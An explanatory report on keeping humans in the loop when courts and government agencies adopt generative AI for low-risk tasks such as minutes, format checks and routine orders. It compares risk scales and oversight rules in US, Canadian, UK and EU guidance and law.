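# Human review of AI in low-risk government and court work

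## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person reviews each output of an AI system and can change or reject it before anyone uses it. Courts and government agencies rely on this review when they introduce AI into office work. They are usually advised to start with simple tasks in which a mistake does little harm, have a person check the output, and train judges and staff before moving to harder work.

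### The work and the people who do it

Much of what a court or an agency produces is routine text. This work includes taking minutes, summarising long files, transcribing recordings, and checking that filings have the right form, fee and signature. It also includes writing letters that tell people what happens next and drafting undisputed orders for a judge to sign. In a court, the work is done by clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and judges, all of whom come under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales. In an agency, caseworkers, intake staff, committee secretaries and their managers do it.

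The tasks look alike in agencies and courts. An intake officer who checks a benefit application for missing documents does much the same job as a clerk who checks an appeal. But the documents are used differently, and different people are responsible for them. A court's text may enter the record of a dispute between two parties, and under the English guidance judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name. In an agency, an official and that official's manager are usually responsible.

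The same guidance lists summarising large bodies of text, sorting and writing emails, and transcribing and summarising meetings as potentially useful jobs for AI. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, add producing hearing minutes, indexing bulky case files, copying names, dates and amounts into templates, and doing a first check of whether an appeal meets the formal requirements. When CEPEJ surveyed 43 member states in October 2025, 33 replied, and 46% of those confirmed that their courts used generative AI. They mentioned summaries and other editorial help most often. Of those that confirmed use, 74% reported standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% reported customised tools (some reported both).

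### Why fluent text can be wrong

Generative AI produces new text, images or sound in response to an instruction. The tools that write text run on large language models. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting it until it predicts the next word, or part of a word, well. When a user types an instruction, the model calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

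That basic procedure does not compare the sentence with a record of what happened. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that the output is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer". Grammar and official tone follow regular patterns in the training text, so the model nearly always gets them right. The name of the person who seconded a motion last Tuesday follows no such pattern, so the model either takes it from the notes it has or fills the gap with a plausible name. Because the sentence reads equally well either way, readers cannot easily tell which the model did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

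A hallucination is false content that a generative AI system presents as fact. In courts, the best-known form is a citation to a case that does not exist. CEPEJ distinguishes output that contradicts the source text from output that adds something false. Suppose a committee voted down a budget, but the AI wrote in the minutes that it passed. A reviewer who plays back that part of the recording will find the contradiction. If the AI instead invented an action item for a member, the reviewer would have no passage to play back and would need to know the whole meeting to be sure that nobody mentioned it. CEPEJ regards hallucinations as inevitable, or at best something developers can reduce.

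Retrieval-augmented generation is a common way to reduce errors in AI answers. The system first finds passages in a chosen set of documents, then writes an answer from them. A court might restrict a tool to its own rules and published forms. The method also helps the reviewer, who can check the answer against the passage. Errors can still occur because the search can return the wrong passage and the model can misstate the right one. The National Center for State Courts' *Guidance for Use of AI and Generative AI in Courts* (2024) cautioned US courts about this, citing a Stanford preprint, *Hallucination-Free?*, that found inaccuracies in the AI research tools of Westlaw and Lexis, the big commercial legal databases.

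Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. A secretary with automation bias leaves a wrong date in the minutes because the draft has it, or fails to notice that the draft omits a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system made it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a human formally took it.

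### Three degrees of human involvement

Take a committee that meets every month and an AI system that turns the recording of each meeting into minutes.

With a human in the loop, the system writes a draft, and the committee's secretary compares it with the recording or handwritten notes, corrects it and approves it before the members receive it.

With a human on the loop, the system sends the minutes to members and files them by itself. A supervisor reads perhaps one set in ten, and can correct it, withdraw it or switch the tool off.

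Under full automation, the system records, drafts, sends and files without human review. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls this "human-out-of-the-loop", the news site DIGIT reported in August 2026. An office can also end up without human review unintentionally. The UK Government's *Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* describes an employee who privately uses generative AI to write a report, then forgets to check it or has no time to.

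The words "in" and "on" don't explain the difference between the first two arrangements very well. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead draw a causal distinction, based on whether an output takes effect if the person does nothing. A human in the loop works as a gate, because the output has no effect unless they act. A human on the loop works as a switch, able to redirect a process that runs anyway. Baum and Laux place the boundary between two neighbouring levels of an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts.

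One version of the minutes tool sends the draft when the secretary approves it, and another sends it at five o'clock on Friday unless the secretary objects. The difference can look like a minor software setting, but if the secretary is ill that week, the first version sends the minutes late and the second sends them on time without the secretary having read them.

Whether a human is in the loop or on it depends on whether the reviewer can step in before a particular output takes effect, not on how many days go by. For Baum and Laux, a mandatory approval puts a human in the loop, however routine it has become. A weekly audit of minutes that members already have is on the loop, and its main use is to improve later sets. A single tool can also have a human in the loop for some functions but not others. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but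 picks its own route. Similarly, a secretary may approve every set of minutes while the transcript they are based on goes into the archive unread.

A secretary who clicks "approve" on minutes without reading them still meets the causal definition of a human in the loop. Baum and Laux therefore add that people also need the capacity, information and authority to make their position count. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person approves an output and takes responsibility for it, but it doesn't establish whether that person read the output.

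### One phrase, several meanings

Official documents do not use these terms consistently, partly because "human in the loop" comes from several fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human had to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human had to authorise an action, and to machine learning, where human responses were used for further training. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* still applies the phrase to roles ranging from giving a system feedback to making the final decision.

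Guidance differs on whether checking a sample of documents counts as keeping a human in the loop. In March 2024, the National Center for State Courts' *AI and the Courts* (2024) used "human-in-the-loop" for checking every document and "human-on-the-loop" for periodic spot checks. The center's August guide kept the spot checks but dropped the term "human-on-the-loop". The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), written for state agencies, includes sampling under "human in the loop" and says a sample may be enough review for repetitive jobs such as converting scanned pages into text. For many other uses, Oregon accepts existing approvals, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, as the control. Reading one document in twenty could therefore count as keeping a human in the loop at an Oregon agency but not in a court that follows the March 2024 text.

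Other sources define human involvement differently. For AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own), Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, asks for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions. The web page *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats a 2019 definition from an EU expert group, in which the human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitors it in operation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a category, the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

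An August 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council describes human-in-the-loop provisions as a significant new trend in US bills on technology and work. Unless a bill defines "human in the loop", it could require a person to read every document or only a few.

From here on, "human in the loop" means that a person reviews each output before it is used, so approving an output without reading it does not count. "Human on the loop" means that a person supervises the system and checks some outputs without approving each one. Spot checks, including Oregon's, are therefore human on the loop.

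### Where the advice to start small came from

The advice for US state courts took its present form in 2024. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports those courts, set up an AI Rapid Response Team with the Conference of Chief Justices and the Conference of State Court Administrators. By then, several courts had sanctioned lawyers for filing citations invented by AI. In its interim guidance of March 2024, which was short and meant for beginners, the team told courts to experiment in ways that "minimize risk and maximize learning". Shay Cleary, the team's staff lead, said in the State Justice Institute's *Rapid Response Team Releases New Guidance on Implementing AI Technologies* that the guidance would let courts "confidently take some initial steps".

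A fuller guide followed on 7 August 2024, after eight months of work and seven interim papers. It added material on deepfakes, judicial ethics, procurement and internal policy, and kept the central sequence:

1. Choose a few simple, low-risk tasks, beginning with internal ones.
2. Have a human expert in the subject review the output, on the presumption that it contains errors, and consider later whether spot checks would be enough.
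3. Train staff and judges to use the approved tools and to review what those tools produce.
4. As people grow comfortable, prepare for advanced tasks, such as entering data, answering the public through a chatbot or drafting orders, and test each one in a pilot, a limited trial with measured results.

The National Center for State Courts also listed some administrative steps alongside these: choosing between open and closed AI models, getting permission, reading the terms of use, and sharing lessons with other courts. The March version put permission after human review, but the August version moved it ahead of the first task.

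Training comes third in the numbered order, but staff need at least some of it before they can review anything. CEPEJ avoids this problem by putting basic staff training in a preparatory phase, before any use of the technology.

Bodies outside the courts now give similar advice. The British cyber security centre, which shares the initials NCSC with the American court body, expects AI agents to be most useful for tasks that are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In a May 2026 checklist on automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) accepts that lower-risk processing may justify lighter oversight.

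The 2024 sequence depends on two assumptions, one of which is that people catch the errors. The guide tells reviewers to expect and find mistakes, so any mistake they miss goes out with the document. The later move to spot checks depends on the same assumption, because a court judges a tool's reliability largely by the errors its reviewers have found.

The other assumption is that practice on easy tasks prepares people for hard ones. On this view, a clerk who has corrected forty sets of AI-drafted minutes should be better at spotting errors in an AI-drafted order, and the court should have learned enough from the minutes to decide whether to let the tool draft orders.

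## Which tasks are low-risk enough to start with?

The usual starting point is office work that a person can check quickly and that involves no decision about anyone, such as internal emails, agendas and minutes. A task is low-risk if people can easily find and undo an AI error in it and the error does not affect anyone's rights. Official guides give broadly the same easy examples but differ on legal research, how closely to check the simplest outputs, and what happens when a judge or caseworker starts relying on a document first produced for office convenience.

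### Criteria for a first task

In its August 2024 guide for US state courts, the National Center for State Courts said that a first task should use only public or non-confidential information and produce output that a person can easily verify. It also advised courts to start with documents for internal use and move on to documents for the public once staff are comfortable with the tools.

The confidentiality condition covers a harm that checking the output does not prevent. The companies behind some free chatbots may keep what users type and train later models on it. A clerk can correct a wrong date in a draft but cannot take back a sealed filing after pasting it into such a tool.

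The center's internal examples are basic research and drafting office communications and policies, training plans for different jobs, and performance evaluations and improvement plans (without identifying information). Its public-facing examples are summaries of published Supreme Court opinions, press releases about upcoming public events, and agendas and minutes of committee meetings.

Performance evaluations are a poor fit for this list. Leaving out the employee's name deals with confidentiality, but the finished evaluation can still keep the employee from being promoted. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which Australian government staff use, lists employment-related decisions among the areas more likely to carry risks that need careful attention.

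Basic research is also a doubtful fit because a slanted answer can be hard to spot. A reviewer can verify a press release in a minute by comparing the date, place and speakers with the programme. Looking up a citation is nearly as easy, but a slanted answer may contain no false citations. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) reports that Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, regards bias as harder to detect than an invented case. A tool asked for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case may draw more on articles from the defence side, because larger firms publish more. Its answer could then lean towards employers even if every source were real.

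### What governments add

Agencies make decisions about individual people, and their criteria focus on the effects of a wrong decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they automate all or part of an administrative decision. It covers how long the decision's effects last and whether the department can reverse them. In earlier wording, the Secretariat described decisions with little or no impact as "reversible and brief".

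The time limit for reversing an error is easy to overlook. A court can correct a wrong hearing date in a notice until the day of the hearing. Once someone has missed the hearing, correcting the mistake takes an application, a new date and perhaps a lawyer's fee.

The number of people affected matters because office text gets reused. A wrong sentence in a letter template misleads more readers than the same sentence in one email. The Canadian secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often when a system handles high volumes or affects many clients.

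Several public bodies also ask whether the job needs AI at all. In *Decide whether AI is the right solution*, the Scottish Government asks whether a simpler solution could achieve the same outcome. The Australian agency notes that alternatives may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. In *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World*, Code for America, a nonprofit that works with governments on public services, recommends traditional software where the logic is well defined and the data are structured.

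The outputs that people can verify most easily often follow a fixed rule, such as a filing fee that depends on the type of case. Ordinary software can apply the rule and give the same answer every time, so some easily checked tasks are poor first projects for generative AI. Generative AI is more useful for messy material, such as a recording of eleven people talking over each other, but the output takes longer to check.

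The two governments give assessors opposite instructions for handling doubt. The Australian agency tells staff to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, and to give the whole project the highest rating that any single risk received. The Canadian secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, and adds up points across 65 risk questions. The Australian rule is safer for a court or agency with little experience of a tool, because most of its early answers will be guesses.

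The Australian method also suits beginners because staff rate the risk before counting any new safeguards, so a promise that somebody will check the output cannot by itself make a task low-risk. Canada does count safeguards, but strong enough ones lower a project's risk score by only 15%. Counting review in full would assume that reviewers catch errors, which a first project should test.

### Four levels of risk

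The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice*, published in August 2025, gives courts a more detailed scale that divides uses into four levels. The consortium is a joint project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells the Westlaw legal database.

| Level | Definition | Examples | Oversight |
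|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Very little chance of legal harm, serious error or an effect on rights; mostly administrative output that a person can easily verify | Spellcheck; meeting summaries; first drafts of emails and presentations; retrieving data from routine filings for internal use; updating dashboards; courthouse wayfinding kiosks | Human on the loop, giving general supervision |
| Moderate | Output informs professional work and must be accurate, but involves no independent legal interpretation and no direct effect on rights without substantial human review | Research on a reliable platform; gathering legal information for internal drafts; transcribing a recording; help with routine procedural filings | Human in the loop, verifying content and citations |
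| High | Output interprets or applies the law in a way that could directly affect rights, due process or the result of a case | Drafting a substantive brief or opinion; predicting reoffending for pretrial release or sentencing | Human in the loop, using legal judgement and making the final determination |
| Unacceptable | AI makes a final decision that belongs to a person, or undermines human discretion or accountability | Automated decisions on incarceration, family relations, health or housing; assessing a witness's credibility | None is enough; AI should not make the decision even with a human in the loop |

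These recommendations are separate from the risk categories in legislation. The consortium describes risk as a continuum and expects the perceived risk of particular tasks to change with the technology.

On this scale, tools that serve the public range from minimal to high risk. A wayfinding kiosk is minimal risk because a visitor sent to the wrong floor can ask at the desk. Public-facing chatbots and intake tools rate as moderate to high.

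The line between minimal and moderate is less firm than it looks in the table. The consortium calls a use moderate partly because diligent people can usually find and fix the errors. Transcription therefore stays moderate only if someone checks the transcript against the recording, and it becomes riskier in an office that skips the check.

The scale's high-risk and unacceptable levels overlap. Drafting an opinion is high-risk and allowed with active review, but the unacceptable level includes cases in which even an initial AI draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". A judge who reads a draft before deciding is open to that influence, and the consortium gives no test for telling a permissible draft from a forbidden one.

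Some judges would rule out AI for certain subjects. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters it was alarming to hear colleagues suggest that AI might one day evaluate claims that racial bias had tainted a conviction or sentence, and called the idea "outrageous".

The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (February 2025) listed opinion drafting and research as moderate-risk uses. Six months later, the consortium moved opinion drafting to high-risk. A court that copied the February list into its own policy would now treat opinion drafting more leniently than the consortium recommends.

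### Where the court guides disagree

The National Center for State Courts helped produce both the 2024 guide and the 2025 levels, but a court that follows one will sometimes go against the other.

The National Center for State Courts' 2024 guide and the consortium's 2025 risk levels differ most clearly on legal research. The guide lists "basic research" as an internal starter task, while the consortium rates research as moderate risk. Summaries of published opinions are likewise a starter task in the guide, but the consortium gives them as an example of a moderate-risk research tool. For data extraction, the difference is reversed. The guide lists it among the advanced tasks to leave for later, while the consortium treats retrieving data from routine filings as minimal risk when the results stay inside the court.

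In practice, the two documents differ on research only over whether a court should start with it. Both call for a person to verify the result before anyone relies on it. The 2025 rating is the better guide on that question, because a beginner can confirm that a case exists but would have to redo much of the research to confirm that the tool found the right cases.

The disagreement over checking matters more. The center's initial period of full review applies to every task, however simple. The consortium asks only for general supervision of minimal-risk uses, even at the start. Under the consortium's approach, a court could let a tool summarize meetings from the first day and have a supervisor look at a few of the summaries.

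A court that checks only a few AI drafts is more likely to miss a recurring problem. Suppose that, on average, one in five sets of AI-drafted minutes misstates a decision, and that a committee meets every month. A secretary who carefully checks all twelve sets in the first year has a 93% chance of coming across at least one such error. A supervisor who reads only one set has a 20% chance. Sparse checking may be enough for a tool with a known record, but it builds that record slowly.

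*Generative AI in legal* (Runyon, 2025) describes an example of a human on the loop from a consortium webinar, in which a clerk monitors an established process for extracting data and spot-checks it for accuracy. An office could combine the two positions by reviewing every output for the first few months to establish the process, then moving to spot checks. The difference hardly matters for a one-off email, because the sender reads the draft anyway.

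### Four tasks put to the same questions

The table applies the criteria to four tasks that courts often consider: writing minutes of a committee meeting, checking the format of briefs (the written arguments that parties file), summarizing a case file for the judge, and drafting a routine order, such as one giving a party two more weeks to respond.

| Question | Committee minutes | Format checks | Case-file summary | Routine order |
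|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the material confidential? | Usually not | Usually not, apart from sealed briefs | Often, at least in part | Sometimes |
| How does a reviewer find an error? | Compare with the recording or notes | Open the brief at the point flagged | Compare each statement with the file, then read the rest for omissions | Compare with the request and the standard wording |
| Can the court undo an error? | Yes, at the next meeting | Yes, unless a party has lost a deadline | Yes, until the judge decides; afterwards it may take an appeal | Yes, if someone notices before the parties act on it |
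| Whom could it harm? | Normally nobody | A party whose brief the court rejects | The parties | The parties, or many people if the fault is in a shared template |
| Would a simpler tool do? | For headings and attendance | For most checks | An index might | Often, a form with blanks |
| A good place to start? | Yes | Yes, if a clerk acts on the flags | No | No |

Minutes are a good task to start with because the people who read them were at the meeting. A member who voted against the budget will object to minutes that record a vote in favour, so members can catch errors the secretary misses. But the rating depends on the meeting. Minutes of a panel that disciplines staff are confidential and affect somebody's job, so they fail two of the questions.

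Software that produces minutes may also combine two levels of risk. The consortium rates summarising a meeting as minimal risk and transcribing a recording as moderate, and many tools transcribe first and then summarise. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and former research fellow Helena Lyng-Olsen reviewed AI use in the courts and found it in both administrative and judicial work, according to Stanford's summary of The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). TechYes' *Ai judges arbitration* reports that they place transcription and translation among the higher-risk uses. A secretary should therefore check the minutes against the recording or handwritten notes as well as the transcript, because the transcript may already contain the mistake.

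Several federal appeals courts already use automated programs to check whether briefs comply with the appellate rules, as Siffert, Connors and Rubin (2025) note in *A Simple Way Courts Can Help Attys Avoid AI Hallucinations*. Much of this format checking needs no generative AI, since ordinary software can count words and detect a missing certificate. Checking whether a party filed on time is harder, because the program must identify the event that started the filing period and the days that don't count.

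The risk depends on how the court uses the tool's result. If the tool wrongly marks a brief as too long, a clerk who opens the brief will see the mistake. But if the system automatically rejects the brief on the last day for filing, the party may lose the appeal. A clerk who opens only the flagged briefs will never see the faults that the tool missed, so during the first months the clerk needs to read some of the unflagged briefs as well.

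Errors in case-file summaries are the hardest of the four to detect, even though summarizing looks like clerical work. A reviewer can check a wrong statement against the relevant page, but has to read the whole file to discover that the summary left out a witness statement, which is the work the summary was meant to save. In Practice Source's *The Pragmatic Court, Part 2*, a newsletter post, Judge Scott Schlegel wants anyone who uses a summary to read the source document too, and to treat the summary as a convenience. Used this way, a summary helps a judge navigate the file but saves less time than its length suggests.

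The consortium does not specifically rate case-file summaries. Under its definitions, a summary is moderate risk when it informs a judge who also reads the file, and close to high risk when the judge relies on it to understand the dispute. A court that wants the benefit early can narrow the task. When any risk is rated medium or higher, the Australian agency gives staff the option of changing the scope or function until the rating is low. For case files, that could mean producing a list of the documents with dates and links, which a clerk can check line by line.

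Routine orders are easier to check than summaries, but their errors can have more serious consequences. A judge can check an order that may be only four lines long against the request in less than a minute. But the judge's signature gives the order legal force, so a wrong date binds the parties until the court corrects it. The consortium rates drafting routine orders as moderate to high risk, and the National Center for State Courts lists automated drafting of orders among its advanced tasks. For the simplest orders, a form with blanks for the name and date would be enough and would leave less room for error.

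Drafting errors can end up in a judge's opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed an intern's use of generative AI for a flawed opinion when the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned him about it. Neals then banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers. A routine order is a smaller job than an opinion, but it is also issued under a judge's name.

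Agencies have close equivalents of these tasks. Checking a benefit application for empty fields resembles a format check, and summarizing a claimant's history resembles the case-file summary. But a judge's order usually concerns the parties to one case, while an agency may send the same notice to thousands of people, so an agency has more reason to check the template before any single letter.

### How the use changes the risk

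A judge's assistant asks an AI tool for a one-page summary of each case next week, to book rooms and interpreters. If a summary omits a witness, the hearing may run late. A month later the judge, short of time, reads one of these summaries before a hearing instead of the file. The same omission could now affect who wins, even though the tool is still producing the same kind of summary.

Canada builds this distinction into its federal rules on automated decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility for a program, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. They do not cover a generative AI summary of an unclassified news article for team members, or a chatbot that directs clients to government websites. The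 rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision. They also apply to a small pilot if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, so keeping a trial small does not by itself make it low-risk.

The risk of other tools also changes with how they are used. Runyon's example is scheduling software, which is normally minimal-risk but becomes high-risk when a court uses it for urgent national security cases. Translation can start as a research aid and later be used to support a decision.

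The advice to begin with internal documents is safe only for papers that play no part in a decision about a person. Starting with internal documents does protect the public from early mistakes and the court from embarrassment, but some of the most consequential papers in a courthouse never leave it. A bench memo, which sets out the facts and arguments of a case for the judge, is internal, and so is a caseworker's note on whether a claimant seems truthful. A mistake in a bench memo is also less likely to be noticed than one in a press release that thousands of people could read, because the memo may have only one reader, who is relying on it.

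Risk depends on how a document is used, but no busy office would assess every document afresh. Lists of low-risk tasks can serve as defaults, provided that each entry names the use along with the task. From the entry "Summaries of case files for booking rooms and interpreters", staff can see what they may do, and the judge can see that the summary wasn't prepared for deciding the case.

Runyon reports a quicker test suggested by Judge Bowon Kwon of South Korea's IP High Court. Judges should ask whether they would delegate the task to another person, and whether they would be comfortable delegating it publicly. The first question is too permissive for choosing starter tasks, because judges already delegate research and first drafts to law clerks. The second rules out more tasks, because many judges would be comfortable saying that software drafted the agenda, but far fewer would say they relied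 on it to learn what was in the evidence.

Noticing when a use has changed is harder. The Australian agency tells staff to revise their assessment when a project's functions or user groups change, and Canada requires an update when a system's scope changes. Both instructions work for planned changes, but when a judge starts relying on a summary, nobody reports it as a change. The UK Government warns that unchecked use in everyday administration is likely to go unnoticed until the problem grows into a crisis. A supervisor can check for unplanned changes by asking every few months who reads each AI output and what they do with it.

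### What judges who use AI call lower-risk

Judges who took up AI early have mostly settled on similar tasks. In October and November 2025, the consortium interviewed 13 state and federal judges in 10 states for about an hour each, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*. The judges, who were kept anonymous, ranged from trial judges to chief justices. The researchers chose them as early adopters, so the interviews describe how interested judges use AI but don't measure how common AI use is among judges.

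Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the judges mainly used AI for what the researchers called "lower-risk" tasks: generating ideas for speeches, planning legal education events, updating staff training and transcribing meeting notes. Samuel Thumma, an Arizona appeals judge, says in the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that he also uses AI mostly for "law-adjacent" work such as writing articles.

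Some of the interviewed judges had gone further and tried AI for summarising documents, thinking up questions for oral argument and drafting opinions, but they used it for opinions only after deciding the case themselves. Deciding first keeps an AI draft from influencing the decision, but the judge still has to check the draft's reasoning and citations.

Several judges compared the tool to a judicial intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. Unlike the official lists, their rule recognizes that ease of checking depends on the person as well as the task. A judge with twenty years of bankruptcy cases can spot a wrong statement of bankruptcy law at once, but a judge who transferred from the criminal courts last month may not, and should therefore start with a different question.

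Several of the judges interviewed avoided AI for legal research because verifying the output took so long that they saved no time. A wider survey suggests that many of their colleagues disagree. Researchers at Northwestern University and partner organisations approached a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies, according to Reed Smith's *Live from judicial orbit*. LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that legal research was the most common use of AI among chambers staff, at 39.8%, followed by document review at 16.7%. Some judges were unsure how their staff used AI. The 22% response rate makes the exact figures uncertain, but they suggest that many chambers did not begin with speeches and agendas.

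Few courts can look up how a tool has performed before choosing it. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) mapped 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or in development across administrative, civil and family justice in the UK. Most were for internal use or relied on generative AI, and only a small minority had a publicly available evaluation.

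## What do laws and official policies require?

Most rules for government agencies impose strict duties only when AI influences a decision about a person, and require little for tools that draft minutes or sort post. Court policies, however, usually call for judges and staff to check everything a generative tool produces, even for minor tasks, and warn against letting it decide a case.

The rules also differ in legal force. The EU AI Act is legislation. The American and Canadian rules for agencies are binding instructions from central government. The UK government's AI Playbook and several of the judicial documents are guidance.

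### US federal agencies

Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets the current rules for AI use in US executive agencies. It covers independent regulators but not the courts, so it applies to an administrative law judge who hears disability appeals inside the Social Security Administration but not to a federal district judge.

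The strict duties apply when AI is "high-impact", meaning that its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Effects on access to housing, credit, employment and government services count. A use that meets this definition is high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

Under the memorandum, AI can be used in deciding benefit claims without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for the result. The memorandum gives no way to measure this. An agency may not know whether an officer read the claim file or relied only on an AI summary of it.

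For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the tool before using it;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the tool reviews and the official accepting the risk signs;
- monitor the tool in use, with periodic human review;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight suitable for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable;
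- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public send in feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the required practices, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices in writing, on the ground that compliance would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

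The other way is to run a pilot of limited scale and duration, which is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. Canada does not exempt pilots that feed into real decisions. This is safer, because an applicant wrongly turned away during a trial loses as much as one wrongly turned away later.

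None of the seven practices applies to AI uses that are not high-impact. An agency that uses AI to draft committee minutes, for example, must still follow general rules on privacy and records, but M-25-21 does not require anyone to read the minutes. The memorandum also does not create rights for the public, so a claimant who suspects that nobody checked the file would have to rely on another law.

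### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the required human involvement on a system's impact. A department's score on the federal questionnaire places its system at one of four impact levels, which range from minor, brief effects to severe, permanent ones. The system may make decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. Requirements for outside review of the system and for explaining decisions to clients also increase with the level.

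The requirement for a human decision concerns who makes the final decision. A caseworker who refuses a permit after reading only an AI summary of the application has still made that decision.

The UK government published its AI Playbook for civil servants and other public bodies in February 2025. One of its ten principles is that an organisation should have meaningful human control at the right stages. Under the Playbook, people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. It has no scale or list for classifying risk, so each department has to work out for itself which of its decisions are high-risk. For services that have to respond at once, such as chatbots, the Playbook relies on testing before launch and regular checks afterwards, which amounts to a human on the loop.

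### Which court tools the EU counts as high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Point 8(a) covers tools meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also applies to arbitration and other ways of settling disputes out of court when the outcome binds a party.

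Whether point 8(a) applies depends on who will use the tool. It does not cover a lawyer's AI summary of the evidence, because the lawyer acts for a party, but it could cover the same summary if a court commissioned it from an expert. It also does not cover administrative bodies that decide cases without being courts, such as competition authorities, though other entries in the annex may.

A tool on the list can still escape the high-risk label under Article 6(3) of the Act if it does not materially influence decisions. It must do one of four things:

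1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a tool that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or behaviour. The provider, normally the company that develops the tool, decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before selling the tool and must register the tool, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

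The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give the most detailed explanation of how court work is classified. The table lists some of their examples.

| Treatment | Examples from the draft |
|---|---|
| Outside the court entry | Transcribing hearings; anonymising judgments; checking that a party has paid the court fee; assigning cases by workload and specialism; answering procedural questions on a court's website; summarising judgments for the public; arranging events in the evidence into a chronology |
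| Inside or close to the entry, but exempt | Sorting new claims by type; proofreading a judgment; comparing a judge's finished draft with the file to find facts that the draft does not address |
| High-risk | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case and suggesting how they apply; drafting small-claims decisions; drafting orders for payment that nobody disputes |

Most of the starter tasks that court guides recommend therefore fall under the lighter requirements. In agency work, flagging incomplete forms so that staff can return them could also qualify as a narrow procedural task. But a tool can easily lose the exemption. One that sorts new claims no longer qualifies if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, unless it makes only technical checks. A tool that files visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" would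 not.

Two of the classifications are surprising. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but leaves transcription outside the entry because the tool's purpose is only to record. The American consortium rates transcription as moderate risk on its four-level scale. The Commission also leaves out chronologies, on the assumption that the tool organises the evidence without evaluating it. That assumption is doubtful, because a tool that builds a timeline from two thousand pages has to choose which events to include, and a judge who relies on the timeline will not notice if it omits a phone call.

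The Commission tells providers that they cannot classify a system as low-risk just because they require human involvement, which matches the American position. Vendors also cannot lower the classification by splitting a product into parts. If one module extracts facts, another finds similar cases and a third proposes text for the judgment, the provider has to assess them together.

The classification follows the provider's stated purpose, and under the draft, how a judge actually uses the system is not decisive. A summariser sold for booking rooms and interpreters is therefore initially classed as not high-risk, even if a judge later relies on it before a hearing. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this by placing the provider's duties on an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is less clear whether one judge's habit would count as such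 a change.

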